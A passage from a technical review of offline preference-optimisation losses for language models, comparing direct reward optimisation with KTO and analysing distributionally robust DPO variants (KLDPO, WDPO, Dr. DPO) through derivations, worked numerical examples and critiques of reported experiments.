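In the running example, the two responses have log-ratios of +2 and −1. With tau at 0.1, scores of 1 and 0, and a current value of 0.6 for the prompt, the first residual is 1 − 0.6 − 0.2 = +0.2 and the second is 0 − 0.6 + 0.1 = −0.5. Training therefore pushes the first response up and pushes the second down 2.5 times as hard. If the value stayed at 0.6, the pushes would stop at log-ratios of +4 and −6, where both residuals are zero. If the first response overshot to +5, its residual would be −0.1 and training would push it back down. KTO's pushes fade with distance from the reference point, but they never stop or change direction.

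Training also updates the value function. For this policy and these two responses, the loss is lowest when the value is the average of $r - \tau h$, which is (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. The residuals are then +0.35 and −0.35, so the two responses get equal and opposite pushes, as they would in DPO.

The right value depends on how hard the prompt is. Suppose every response scores either 1 or 0, and tau is still 0.1. The table shows the exact value for three prompts and the log-ratios at which training would stop.

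| Share of the reference model's responses that score 1 | $V^*(x)$ | Final log-ratio, score 1 | Final log-ratio, score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8% | 0.60 | +4.0 | −6.0 |
| 50% | 0.93 | +0.7 | −9.3 |
| 90% | 0.99 | +0.1 | −9.9 |

A good response to the hardest prompt can become 55 times as likely, because good responses to it start with so little probability. Good responses to the easiest prompt already have 90% of the probability, so they can hardly become more likely. A single value for all three prompts would give at least two of them the wrong targets.

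### When the loss has only one solution

The best policy and its value function minimise the loss because together they make every residual zero. Richemond and colleagues prove that no other pair does so, provided that the source of the collected responses can produce exactly the responses that the reference model can. If every residual is zero, the policy equals $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x, y)/\tau)$ divided by $\exp(V(x)/\tau)$, and only one value of $V(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, as they must. Training can therefore adjust the two networks without enforcing any link between them.

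If the source never produces some kinds of response, the last step of the proof fails. For example, if a solution has a tau of 0.1, raising $V(x)$ by 0.1 and lowering the log-ratio of every response the source can produce by 1 keeps all the residuals at zero. Those responses become 2.7 times less likely, and the lost probability can go to responses that nobody has scored. Like DPO, the method can then make good responses less likely without increasing the loss.

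The theorem also applies to the full distribution that the data come from, whereas training uses a finite sample. If each prompt has exactly one response, a value network could memorise the scores and bring the loss to zero while the policy stayed identical to the reference model. The method works on such data only if the value network learns what scores responses to similar prompts usually receive. Richemond and colleagues' experiments depend less on this because UltraFeedback has several scored responses to each prompt.

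### Why the value function is more than a baseline

In most reinforcement learning, the policy generates its own training responses. Subtracting a value from the reward then makes the updates less noisy without changing their average direction, because $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ averages to zero over the policy's own responses. This average is generally not zero over responses from another source, so the value function affects what the policy learns. With a value of 0 instead of 0.6, the residuals in the running example would be +0.8 and +0.1, and training would also raise the probability of the bad response.

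The penalty on drift changes in a similar way. Expanding the square in the loss gives a squared log-ratio term, which pulls each log-ratio back towards zero. This term has the same gradient as the KL penalty in RLHF when the responses come from the policy itself, but with a fixed dataset it restrains only the responses in the data.

Richemond and colleagues also bound the harm from an inaccurate value function. Let $\mu$ be the source of the responses, $\pi_V$ the policy that training reaches with some fixed $V$, and $V^{\pi_V}$ the value function that best fits that policy. Then, for every response,

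$$\left|\log\frac{\pi_V(y \mid x)}{\pi^*(y \mid x)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{2}{\tau}\,\max_{y'}\left|\big(V^{\pi_V}(x) - V(x)\big)\left(1 - \frac{\pi_V(y' \mid x)}{\mu(y' \mid x)}\right)\right|$$

If the policy makes no response more than twice as likely as the source does, an error of 0.05 in the value could make a response's probability wrong by a factor of up to 2.7 at a tau of 0.1, or up to about 1.1 at a tau of 1. The bound falls to zero when the policy and the source are the same, which is consistent with the argument about baselines.

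In practice, Richemond and colleagues multiply the policy's updates by $1/\tau$ because they suspect that the loss is much more sensitive to one network than to the other. Their printed algorithm omits $\tau$ from the squared log-ratio term. This makes no difference when $\tau = 1$, their main setting, but at other values a developer should follow the derivation instead.

### Does KTO assume one partition function for all prompts?

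Richemond and colleagues object that KTO treats the partition function as constant across the prompts in a batch. This is true in practice, where developers estimate one reference point per microbatch, but KTO's definition gives each prompt its own reference point.

By contrast, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) write in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* that KTO drops the partition function and maximises human utility instead. This is closer to how the loss behaves, because KTO never tries to match a log-ratio to a reward. The label alone decides whether a response goes up or down, and a wrong reference point changes only the strength of the update. At a beta of 0.1, an error of 10 in the reference point lowers the largest possible weight from 0.25 to about 0.20. In direct reward optimisation, a wrong value changes the target and can reverse the update, as the example with a value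 of 0 showed. Accurate values for individual prompts therefore matter more to direct reward optimisation than to KTO.

KTO's shared reference point cannot account for how little room a good response to an easy prompt has to become more likely, so KTO keeps raising its probability at nearly full strength.

### The policy-only variant

A second trainable network takes memory and computation, so Richemond and colleagues also derived a version without one. For any fixed policy, the best value for a prompt is the average of $r - \tau h$ over the source's responses to it. Putting this average into the loss leaves half the variance of the same quantity:

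$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \frac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \mu}\big(r(x, y) - \tau\, h(x, y)\big)\Big]$$

Estimating a variance takes at least two responses to the same prompt. With two, the loss is proportional to

$$\Big(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2) - \tau\,\big[h(x, y_1) - h(x, y_2)\big]\Big)^2$$

This is a loss on pairs, and the value function cancels, as the partition function does in DPO. Replacing the difference in scores with a fixed 1 in favour of the response the rater preferred gives the loss of identity preference optimisation (IPO), a relative of DPO that targets a set margin instead of an ever larger one. In the running example, the log-ratios are currently 3 apart. The scores differ by 1, so both losses reach zero when the log-ratios are 10 apart.

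For data with one response per prompt, Richemond and colleagues take the variance across a batch of different prompts. This is mathematically equivalent to giving every prompt in the batch the same value, which is the assumption they criticise in KTO. They report, without giving figures, that this variant can beat the fine-tuned starting model but is less competitive than DRO-V, the version with a value network.

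### The experiments against KTO

Richemond and colleagues compared DRO-V with KTO on two instruction-tuned T5 models, with 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They trained on UltraFeedback, with its scores rescaled to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and used Google's PaLM 2 to choose between answers to 5,000 test prompts. The table shows how often the first method won.

| Comparison | 770 million | 3 billion |
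|---|---|---|
| DRO-V against the starting model | 78.9% | 81.5% |
| KTO against the starting model | 67.5% | 78.2% |
| DRO-V against KTO | 63.4% | 57.5% |

The direct comparisons have standard deviations of about one percentage point across five sets of test prompts, so the choice of prompts cannot explain DRO-V's lead. But the lead is smaller on the larger model. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect a wide lead on models several times larger.

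Tau made a considerable difference to both methods. Against the starting model, the smaller model had these win rates:

| Tau (beta in KTO) | DRO-V | KTO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 70.5% | 63.5% |
| 1 | 78.9% | 61.9% |
| 5 | 76.6% | 67.5% |

DRO-V's worst result is better than KTO's best. But KTO did best at the highest value tested, so a higher one might have improved its result. Richemond and colleagues report no search over KTO's learning rate, which KTO's inventors say is the setting that matters most. They tried four learning rates for DRO-V, from $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-4}$, and its win rate stayed between 73.7% and 78.9%.

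They also varied the value function's design, this time training the smaller model for a quarter as long. The results are again win rates against the starting model.

| Networks | One value per batch | Multiple values per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and value function share a network | 57.6% | 55.5% |
| Separate networks | 72.1% | 76.6% |

Separate networks account for most of the improvement, but they also use the most computing resources. With separate networks, using multiple values adds 4.5 points. Richemond and colleagues describe these values in one place as depending on the prompt and in another as one value per token, so the gain may not come entirely from letting the value vary by prompt.

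This experiment is the most direct evidence on the partition-function objection, and it supports the objection only in part. Even with one shared value per batch, direct reward optimisation won 72.1% of comparisons after the shorter training, while the best KTO run won 67.5% after full training. Something other than the shared baseline must therefore explain much of KTO's deficit.

One possible explanation for the difference in results is that DRO-V received more information than KTO. DRO-V used the full scores. For KTO, Richemond and colleagues marked a response good if its score was above its batch's average and bad otherwise, with no extra weight for extreme scores. This discards the difference between a mediocre response and a terrible one. It also makes the label depend on which other responses happen to be in the batch. In a batch of 32, a response a tenth of a standard deviation above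 the overall average would count as good only about 71% of the time. KTO's inventors recommend giving extreme scores more weight, which might have recovered some of this information. A fairer test of the two losses would give both methods the same binary labels. It would also fit Richemond and colleagues' case for DRO, which rests on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, whereas UltraFeedback's scores come from a language model.

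Length may have helped DRO-V as well, because judge models often score longer answers higher and the evaluation did not correct for this. Richemond and colleagues credit DRO-V's wins to a mixture of helpfulness and concision, but its answer is usually the longer one in the eight examples they print. When a prompt asks for a product review to be labelled good or bad, for example, the KTO model gives a two-word label, while the DRO-V model writes a long paragraph about the reviewer's mixed feelings.

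### Tests on larger models

In *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025) used both methods as baselines for their own, training newer models, including Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, again on UltraFeedback. On all six models, direct reward optimisation's answers were closer than KTO's to the dataset's top-rated responses, by two measures of text similarity. They did not compare the two methods head to head, but their own method generally beat KTO more often than it beat direct reward optimisation. On AlpacaEval with Llama-3-8B, for example, GPT-4o preferred their method's answers to KTO's 62.4% of the time and to direct reward optimisation's 58.1% of the time.

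This is weak support for Richemond and colleagues' result. Every method used a tau or beta of 1 and a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, which is 20 times what KTO's inventors recommend for an 8-billion-parameter model. For all six models, Faye and colleagues' method beat KTO more often than it beat plain supervised fine-tuning on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, which suggests that KTO was not working properly. Direct reward optimisation had trouble too, as its KL divergence from the reference model kept growing on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. This problem was not apparent in the T5 experiments.

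Faye and colleagues blame the joint training of the policy and value function, and replace the value network with a sum over the scored responses to each prompt. Taken literally, their formula sets target probabilities for those responses that add up to one, leaving no probability for any other response. That would draw the policy towards the dataset's wording, which the similarity measures reward. The method also needs several responses per prompt, and its results worsened as Faye and colleagues removed some.

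### Keeping the squared loss without the value network

DRO-V seems to have been used little. Matrenok and colleagues left it out of their experiments in 2025, partly because it had no open implementation. When Chen and colleagues chose an offline method for Bathys in 2026, they compared only KTO and DPO. However, several later methods keep the squared loss and find the prompt-dependent term in another way.

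Estimating the partition function by sampling is one possibility, but it can be hopelessly noisy, because rare responses with very high rewards dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that with normally distributed rewards and a beta of 0.1, a usable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples. They change the reward instead. The new reward is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher than the response in question. A response that beats 90% of them gets 0.9, whatever the original scale. If scores are continuous, these rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1 for every prompt, so the partition function is always

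$$Z = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

At a beta of 0.1, $\beta \log Z$ is about 0.77, so the response at 0.9 has a target log-ratio of +1.3 and a median response has one of −2.7. Richemond and colleagues criticised KTO for assuming one constant for all prompts. That assumption is exactly right here, because the reward now includes the adjustment for each prompt.

Matrenok and colleagues trained 225 models with each method and picked the best settings on separate validation data. On AlpacaEval 2, with a correction for answer length, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 49.8% of comparisons when trained on UltraFeedback with their method and 39.4% when trained with DPO. With Mistral 7B on the same data, the two methods tied at 38.8%. On LeetCode programming problems, the Llama model's programs passed 32.7% of tests with their method and 30.2% with DPO. Matrenok and colleagues left out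 KTO, citing its distance from the RLHF objective and its weaker results in the SimPO experiments. Their results therefore support learning from scores with a squared loss, but do not bear on DRO-V's lead over KTO. Their method also needs scores for new responses generated by the reference model, which logs of user ratings cannot provide.

Cohere has used the two-response form of the policy-only loss to train a commercial language model. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on that model, describes a loss that sums the squared difference in $r - \beta h$ over all pairs of responses to a prompt. Cohere used it both on fixed datasets and on new responses from the policy. The loss works with responses from any source, provided that each prompt has at least two.

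Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, estimate the value before training begins. They generate eight answers to each mathematics problem with the reference model, mark each as right or wrong, and use the results to compute $V^*(x)$. The policy then trains on its own new answers, one per problem, with the squared loss. Sampling is practical here because the rewards are only 0 or 1 and the estimate uses a coefficient of 0.5. The policy uses a coefficient of 0.001, so the estimated value is not the one implied by the policy's own objective. This mismatch would distort the targets with a fixed dataset, but here the policy generates its own responses, so the value function is close to an ordinary baseline again.

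On MATH500, their 7-billion-parameter model scored 76.2%, compared with 74.4% for PPO and 73.2% for GRPO, after 11 hours of training instead of about 20. At 1.5 billion parameters, the scores were nearly equal (57.8%, compared with 57.0% for PPO and 58.0% for GRPO), but training was again faster. The method trains faster because it needs neither the value network that PPO uses nor the several new answers to each problem that GRPO generates.

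## How does training for the worst case change the DPO loss?

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) keeps DPO's preference pairs and its loss for each pair, but replaces the plain average of those losses with the highest average that any distribution close to the data could produce. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) introduces two algorithms based on this idea, KLDPO and WDPO.

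Both algorithms assume that the training pairs come from a population that may differ from the people who will use the model. Xu and colleagues mention differences in region, demographic group, language and period. In their example, someone stressed at work asks for advice. One reply offers sympathy and the other practical steps. If most raters prefer sympathy, DPO trains the model to be sympathetic, which will disappoint users who mostly want practical steps.

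### Planning for the worst distribution

Most statistical methods minimise an expected cost under one distribution. Robust optimisation minimises the cost under the worst value in a set of possible values, without assigning them probabilities. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019), a review of the field, describes both approaches alongside DRO, which minimises the expected cost under the worst distribution in a set of distributions. In a later survey with the same title, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) define this set, called the ambiguity set, as a family of distributions consistent with the available information.

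For preference pairs, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\;\max_{P:\,D(P,\hat P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)\sim P}\big[\ell_\theta(x, y_w, y_l)\big]$$

Here $\ell_\theta$ is the DPO loss for one pair, $\hat P$ is the observed distribution, $D$ is a measure of distance, and the radius $\rho$ sets the size of the ambiguity set. The objective evaluates each policy on the distribution in the set that gives it the highest average loss. With a radius of zero, the set contains only $\hat P$ and the objective is the same as DPO's. Users' average loss cannot exceed this worst case if their distribution lies inside the set, but there is no such guarantee if it lies outside.

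Suppose 100 raters compare the two replies about stress, and 80 prefer the sympathetic one. DPO's loss is lowest when the policy predicts an 80% preference for sympathy. If the ambiguity set contains every share from 60% to 90%, the robust optimum is to predict 60%, because for any prediction above 50% the loss is highest when sympathy has its smallest share. At a beta of 0.1, DPO would multiply the odds of the sympathetic reply over the practical one by about a million, while robust training would multiply them by 58. If the set included 50%, robust training on these ratings would leave the reference model's odds unchanged.

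In this example, the robust policy is less confident about what people want, so it stays closer to the reference model.

### Changes that the ambiguity set allows

In Xu and colleagues' theory, each data point contains a prompt, two responses and a label, and the adversary may change their joint distribution. The distance measure determines which changes are possible.

With the KL divergence, the adversary can only reweight existing examples, because giving any probability to an example outside the dataset makes the divergence infinite. A radius of about 0.105 lets the adversary raise the share of raters who want practical steps from 20% to 40%. If no rater had chosen the practical reply, training for the worst case would not protect the users who want it, however large the radius.

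The Wasserstein distance instead measures how far the adversary would have to move examples to turn one distribution into the other. Xu and colleagues' algorithm uses the version of order 2, which takes the root mean square of the distances. A set of distributions defined this way can include prompts and responses that nobody collected, if they are close to collected ones. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chosen distance may not match what people regard as similar. For example, two prompts that differ only in the word "not" might be close by one measure, even though they call for opposite answers.

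Other researchers use different uncertainty sets. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) uses total variation distance to guard against changes in the prompts. With a radius of 0.1, an adversary limited to the existing pairs could move 10% of the probability from the pairs with the lowest loss to the pair with the highest. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) restricts the uncertainty to the labels, and *TPO* (2026) combines changes in the proportions of groups with changes inside each group. According to *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Sahu and Wells (2025) apply the min-max objective to REBEL, which uses a squared loss on pairs.

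### KLDPO: more weight for high-loss pairs

For a fixed policy and $n$ pairs with losses $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_n$, the adversary's task under a KL limit is to choose weights $p_i$ that solve

$$\max_p \sum_i p_i\,\ell_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i p_i \log(n\,p_i) \le \rho, \qquad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

Give the KL limit a Lagrange multiplier $\tau$ and the second constraint a multiplier $\mu$. Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $\ell_i - \tau(\log(n\,p_i) + 1) - \mu = 0$, and therefore

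$$p_i = \frac{\exp(\ell_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(\ell_j/\tau)}$$

KLDPO calculates these weights, multiplies each pair's DPO loss by its weight, and takes a gradient step on the sum. This tau is a temperature, unrelated to the tau in direct reward optimisation. A low temperature concentrates the weight on the pairs with the highest loss, and a very high temperature restores DPO's plain average.

In the earlier example of 100 raters, at a point in training where the scaled margin in favour of sympathy is 0.3, the 80 pairs in which the rater chose sympathy have a loss of 0.554 each, and the other 20 have a loss of 0.854 each. The table shows the effect of the temperature. Its last two columns give the policy's prediction at the end of training and the resulting change in the odds of sympathy at a beta of 0.1.

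| Temperature | Weight of a minority pair relative to a majority pair | Minority's share of total weight | Final predicted preference for sympathy | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 1 | 20% | 80% | 1 million |
| 1 | 1.35 | 25% | 67% | 1,024 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 40% | 58% | 25 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 83% | 53% | 3.5 |

The weights depend only on the loss, but a pair can have a high loss because it represents a neglected group of users, because it is difficult, or because the rater made a mistake. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, start from the same theory but give high-loss pairs less weight, because they are concerned with errors in the data.

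KLDPO approximates the stated objective in two ways. First, the developer fixes the temperature instead of the radius that the objective specifies. The temperature that matches a given radius depends on the losses, so it changes during training. At the first step every loss is $\log 2$, so all the weights are equal and the effective radius is zero, whatever the temperature. The effective radius then grows as the losses spread out. In the table's example at a margin of 0.3, a temperature of 1 corresponds to a radius of 0.008 and a temperature of 0.1 to a radius of 0.93.

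Second, KLDPO computes the weights within each batch, so it can reweight only the pairs in that batch. In the Llama experiments, each batch held 128 pairs. If a group of users supplied 1% of the dataset, about 28% of such batches would contain none of that group's pairs, and KLDPO would give the extra weight to other pairs.

Anyone who writes the algorithm from scratch should also check how the weights are scaled. Xu and colleagues subtract the average loss before taking the exponential, and collect losses from all processors to make this average less noisy. The subtraction has no effect if the code then rescales the weights to sum to one. Without rescaling, the average weight is at least 1 and can be much larger. In the example it would be about 2.6 at a temperature of 0.1, which would enlarge the gradient for the whole batch.

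### KLDPO compared with a higher beta

The final predictions in the table follow a simple rule. If the code treats the weights as constants when it computes the gradient, a fixed temperature makes KLDPO minimise

$$\tau \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i}{\tau}\right)\right)$$

Let $p$ be the share of raters who prefer the first response and $q$ the share that the policy predicts. The losses are $-\log q$ and $-\log(1-q)$, so the policy has to minimise $p\,q^{-1/\tau} + (1-p)(1-q)^{-1/\tau}$. The minimum is where

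$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\tau/(1+\tau)}$$

DPO would make the two odds equal. KLDPO multiplies the log-odds by $\tau/(1+\tau)$, which has exactly the same effect as multiplying DPO's beta by $(1+\tau)/\tau$. A temperature $\tau$ of 1 is equivalent to doubling beta, and a temperature of 0.1 to multiplying it by 11.

The equivalence extends to a whole dataset if the raters follow the Bradley-Terry model, there are enough of them, and the policy is flexible enough to fit every prompt separately. Each prompt contributes its own term to the sum, and the same rule minimises all the terms. Under these conditions, a developer could get the same result as KLDPO by raising beta. This is an example of the close connections that Kuhn and colleagues describe between DRO and regularisation, meaning penalties that restrain a model.

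A real network can't minimise the loss on every prompt at once, so KLDPO does differ from a higher beta, because it gives more weight to the prompts with the highest loss. This helps if the loss is high because DPO has fitted a rare kind of prompt poorly. But the loss also stays high wherever raters disagree. If they split evenly on a prompt, the average loss can't fall below 0.693, while if 90% agree it can fall to 0.325. KLDPO therefore keeps giving extra weight to near-ties, even though the network can learn the least from them.

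### WDPO: a penalty on sensitivity to the input

With a Wasserstein set, the adversary can move each example a short distance. To a first approximation, the loss then changes by the gradient of the loss with respect to the example, multiplied by the distance moved in that direction. The adversary does the most damage by moving examples along their gradients, and by moving those with steeper gradients further. If the root-mean-square distance is at most $\rho$, the highest average loss is approximately

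$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{WDPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \big\|\nabla_{z}\,\ell_\theta(z_i)\big\|^2}$$

where $z_i$ stands for the whole example. If two examples have gradients of length 3 and 4, the root mean square is 3.54, so a radius of 0.1 adds 0.354 to the average loss. The penalty favours policies whose loss changes little when the wording changes slightly.

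The theorem that Xu and colleagues use to justify this formula applies when the radius shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. The ambiguity set then shrinks toward the training distribution as the data grow. It protects against chance variation in a finite sample, but protecting against a lasting difference between raters and users requires a radius that does not shrink. The formula is less reliable for a large fixed radius, because the gradient describes only small moves.

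Another problem is that tokens are discrete, so the loss has no gradient with respect to them. Xu and colleagues instead take the gradient with respect to the token embeddings, the vectors the network uses to represent its input. A small change to a token's embedding usually gives a vector that matches no token, so the adversary's examples are generally not real text.

The label is also discrete, and the penalty omits it. In principle, a Wasserstein set can include distributions in which some raters make the opposite choice, with the distance determining how much each changed label counts. But the penalty covers only small changes to the text, so WDPO as implemented has no direct protection against users who would choose the practical reply to the same prompt, as in Xu and colleagues' opening example.

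Xu and colleagues' code also departs from the formula by dropping the square root, because a root mean square over one microbatch is noisy. It instead adds each example's squared gradient length to its loss. They justify this as an upper bound, since $\sqrt{a} < a$ when $a$ exceeds 1. In the example above, the penalty becomes 1.25 instead of 0.354. But if the mean square is below 1, the new penalty is smaller than the original, so it is not an upper bound. This could easily happen, because the gradient contains beta as a factor. At the beta of 0.01 that they used for Llama models, a squared length above 1 requires the gap between the two log-ratios to change by more than 100 per unit of distance.

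WDPO also needs a second gradient calculation for the penalty. Xu and colleagues trained their largest model only with DPO and KLDPO, citing limited computing resources.

### The guarantees and their price

Xu and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the trained parameters approach those that minimise the true worst-case loss. Their proof covers log-linear policies, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\exp(\theta^\top \psi(x, y))$. The features $\psi$ are fixed and have length at most 1, and the parameter vector $\theta$ has length at most $B$. They say the analysis extends to sufficiently smooth neural networks, but it requires a loss that curves upwards in every direction, which is hard to guarantee for a network.

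The proof also requires good data coverage. For every distribution in the ambiguity set, the differences between the features of paired responses must vary in all directions by at least $\lambda$. If no pair contrasted a formal reply with an informal one, for example, the data could not determine the parameter for formality. A larger radius adds distributions to the set, which makes the condition harder to satisfy. Xu and colleagues call the condition moderately restrictive.

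Under these assumptions, the following bound for WDPO holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\big\|\hat\theta_n - \theta^{\mathrm{W}}\big\|^2 \le \sqrt{\frac{8K^2\log(2/\delta)}{\gamma^2\lambda^2 n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\beta^2 e^{4\beta B}}{(1+e^{4\beta B})^2}, \qquad K = \log\big(1+e^{4\beta B}\big)$$

The left side is a squared error, so the bound on the error itself shrinks as $n^{-1/4}$. The corresponding bound for DPO shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$. To halve the bound, DPO needs 4 times as many pairs and WDPO needs 16 times as many. KLDPO has the same rate as WDPO, but its constant grows exponentially as the temperature falls. These are upper bounds, so they do not prove that robust training must learn more slowly. Xu and colleagues leave open whether a better analysis would give a faster rate.

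The constants make the bound very loose. For a beta of 0.1, a $B$ of 10, a $\lambda$ of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the bound on the error with a million pairs is about 35, although no two permitted parameter vectors are more than 20 apart. The bound doesn't rule out any permitted parameter vectors until there are about 10 million pairs.

The proof also has a gap, because it applies a bound that holds for one policy chosen in advance to the trained policy, which depends on the same data. The standard fix is to prove the bound for all policies at once. This would add a term that grows with the number of features and leave the rate at $n^{-1/4}$, apart from a logarithmic factor.

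Even a tight bound would apply only to the exact objective, not to the approximations in the two algorithms. It also would not show which radius to choose. Xu and colleagues tune the temperature and the WDPO penalty as ordinary settings. A developer who wants to tune them for a particular group of users needs some of that group's preferences, and could also add those preferences to the training data.

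### Tests with changed rewards

Xu and colleagues simulated a change in preferences by training on one reward and testing on another. Their smallest experiment used GPT-2 and a collection of short texts labelled by emotion. They trained a classifier to score texts for five emotions and had GPT-2 write two completions from the first four tokens of each text. They assigned preference labels using a mixture of the fear and anger scores, weighted mostly towards fear, and tested the models on mixtures that ranged from pure fear to pure anger.

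DPO did best when the test mixture was close to the training mixture, and its reward fell sharply as the weight moved towards anger. The rewards of KLDPO and WDPO were more stable and higher than DPO's under the shift. DRO predicts this pattern, but a policy that had moved less from the starting model would also produce it, since it would have learned less about writing fearful texts. With a beta of 0.1 and temperatures of 0.5 to 1, the rule derived above makes KLDPO equivalent to DPO with a beta of 0.2 to 0.3. A DPO run in that range would be the natural comparison, but Xu and colleagues used a beta of 0.1 throughout this experiment.

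The second experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and ArmoRM, a reward model that gives separate scores for 19 qualities such as honesty and coherence. Xu and colleagues labelled pairs by the average of two of these scores and tested the models on five measures, most of them different from the two used in training. They repeated this with three choices of training scores, and KLDPO and WDPO beat DPO on all five measures with each choice.

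One of the three cases makes it doubtful that robustness to a shift explains these wins. In that case, the training scores were correctness and helpfulness, which were also two of the five test measures. The robust methods beat DPO even on these two, where the reward had hardly changed. DRO gives up some performance on the training distribution to gain protection elsewhere, so it would not be expected to produce a gain there. It is more likely that DPO's settings were poor. For example, four epochs at a beta of 0.01 may have let the policy drift too far. The simulated shifts are also milder than they sound, because many of ArmoRM's qualities are correlated: a correct answer is usually helpful.

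### The leaderboard results

For the largest experiment, Xu and colleagues generated ten responses to each prompt in HelpSteer2 and paired the one that ArmoRM scored highest with the one it scored lowest. They tested the trained models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose six benchmarks include the hardest level of MATH; IFEval, which checks whether a response follows explicit instructions; and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The table shows some of the results as percentages.

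| Llama model and method | IFEval | BBH | MATH | GPQA | MuSR | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, DPO | 48 | 35 | 8 | 27 | 35 | 17 |
| 1B, KLDPO, temperature 0.05 | 56 | 36 | 8 | 26 | 32 | 18 |
| 1B, WDPO, penalty 0.01 | 52 | 36 | 9 | 25 | 34 | 19 |
| 3B, DPO | 55 | 45 | 8 | 24 | 36 | 30 |
| 3B, KLDPO, temperature 0.005 | 74 | 46 | 19 | 26 | 35 | 32 |
| 3B, WDPO, penalty 0.005 | 62 | 45 | 6 | 25 | 36 | 30 |
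| 8B, DPO | 62 | 50 | 3 | 29 | 44 | 33 |
| 8B, KLDPO, temperature 0.01 | 75 | 51 | 22 | 31 | 36 | 37 |

The biggest changes are at 8 billion parameters, where KLDPO raised IFEval from 62% to 75% and MATH from 3% to 22% but lowered MuSR from 44% to 36%. Most of the MuSR drop came from questions about where characters think objects are, where the score fell from 40% to 26%. Most differences at 1 billion parameters are a point or two. Xu and colleagues give no error bars. The gaps on IFEval and MATH at 8 billion parameters are too wide to come from the choice of test questions, although another training run might give different figures.

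The table does not show scores for the models before preference training, but outside figures suggest that DPO damaged the largest one. Accenture's *llama 3.1 8b instruct*, a catalogue page, lists an IFEval score of 80.4% for the model before this training, higher than its score after either method. On the hardest level of MATH, the research organisation Epoch AI gives a score of 23% for Llama 3.1-8B, which its *Llama 3.1-8B* identifies as the instruction-tuned version. The test conditions were not the same, so small differences mean little. But on these figures, the model roughly kept its mathematical ability after KLDPO and lost some of its ability to follow instructions, while after DPO it lost nearly all of its mathematical ability and more of its ability to follow instructions. Xu and colleagues' own results also point to damage from DPO, since the 8-billion-parameter model's IFEval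 score fell from 62% after two epochs to 53% after four.

Such losses are not unusual. In *Enhancing Human-Like Responses in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.1% to 65.0% on IFEval after training for more human-like replies. But DPO does not always cause them. *Fixing It in Post* (2025) reports that DPO raised the leaderboard averages of fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which reached 81.5% on IFEval. So in Xu and colleagues' experiment, KLDPO outperformed a DPO run that had gone badly.

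Part of the drop in MATH scores may be due to the format of the answers, as in Li's tests on GSM8K. In *Llama-3.1 70B Math Hard doesn't match its dataset*, MaziyarPanahi asked why a larger Llama model had two different MATH scores. The leaderboard's staff replied that they had found a fault in how the software read answers and had rescored the existing responses.

KLDPO may have limited the damage by learning from fewer pairs. Suppose the gap between log-ratios is 0 for one pair and 10 for another. At a beta of 0.01, their losses are 0.693 and 0.644, and DPO gives them nearly equal weight. At a temperature of 0.01, KLDPO gives the first pair about 130 times the weight of the second, so a few pairs dominate each batch. The equivalence with a higher beta does not strictly apply here, because ArmoRM's scores fixed every label and no pair had raters who disagreed. A higher beta would still be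 a simple way to limit drift. Xu and colleagues tried stopping DPO earlier, but they kept beta at 0.01 for all the Llama models.

The leaderboard is a poor test of preference shift. Its questions have correct answers or instructions that a program can check, and these don't change with the model's users. A model could score well and still offer sympathy to people who want practical advice. The emotion and ArmoRM experiments test preference shift better because the reward changes, but classifiers supplied both the old and new preferences. A direct test would train on the choices of raters from one country or age group and have people from a different one judge the results.

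## Should a robust method trust or distrust the pairs it gets wrong?

KLDPO gives the most weight to the pairs with the highest loss, while Distributionally Robustifying DPO (Dr. DPO), which Wu and colleagues built on the same theory, gives those pairs the least. A loss above 0.693 means that the implicit reward ranks the two responses in the opposite order to the label. The policy needs more training on such pairs if its ranking is wrong, but it should not learn from pairs whose labels are wrong.

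### How Dr. DPO weights the pairs

Wu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of noise. Pointwise noise consists of poor responses, such as film reviews full of meaningless chatter. Pairwise noise consists of swapped labels, where the worse response is labelled as chosen. They argue that DPO is already robust to poor responses, and designed Dr. DPO to handle swapped labels.

Let $h_i$ be the log-likelihood of the label on pair $i$, which is the DPO loss with the opposite sign, so $h_i = -\ell_i$. For $n$ pairs, the Dr. DPO loss is

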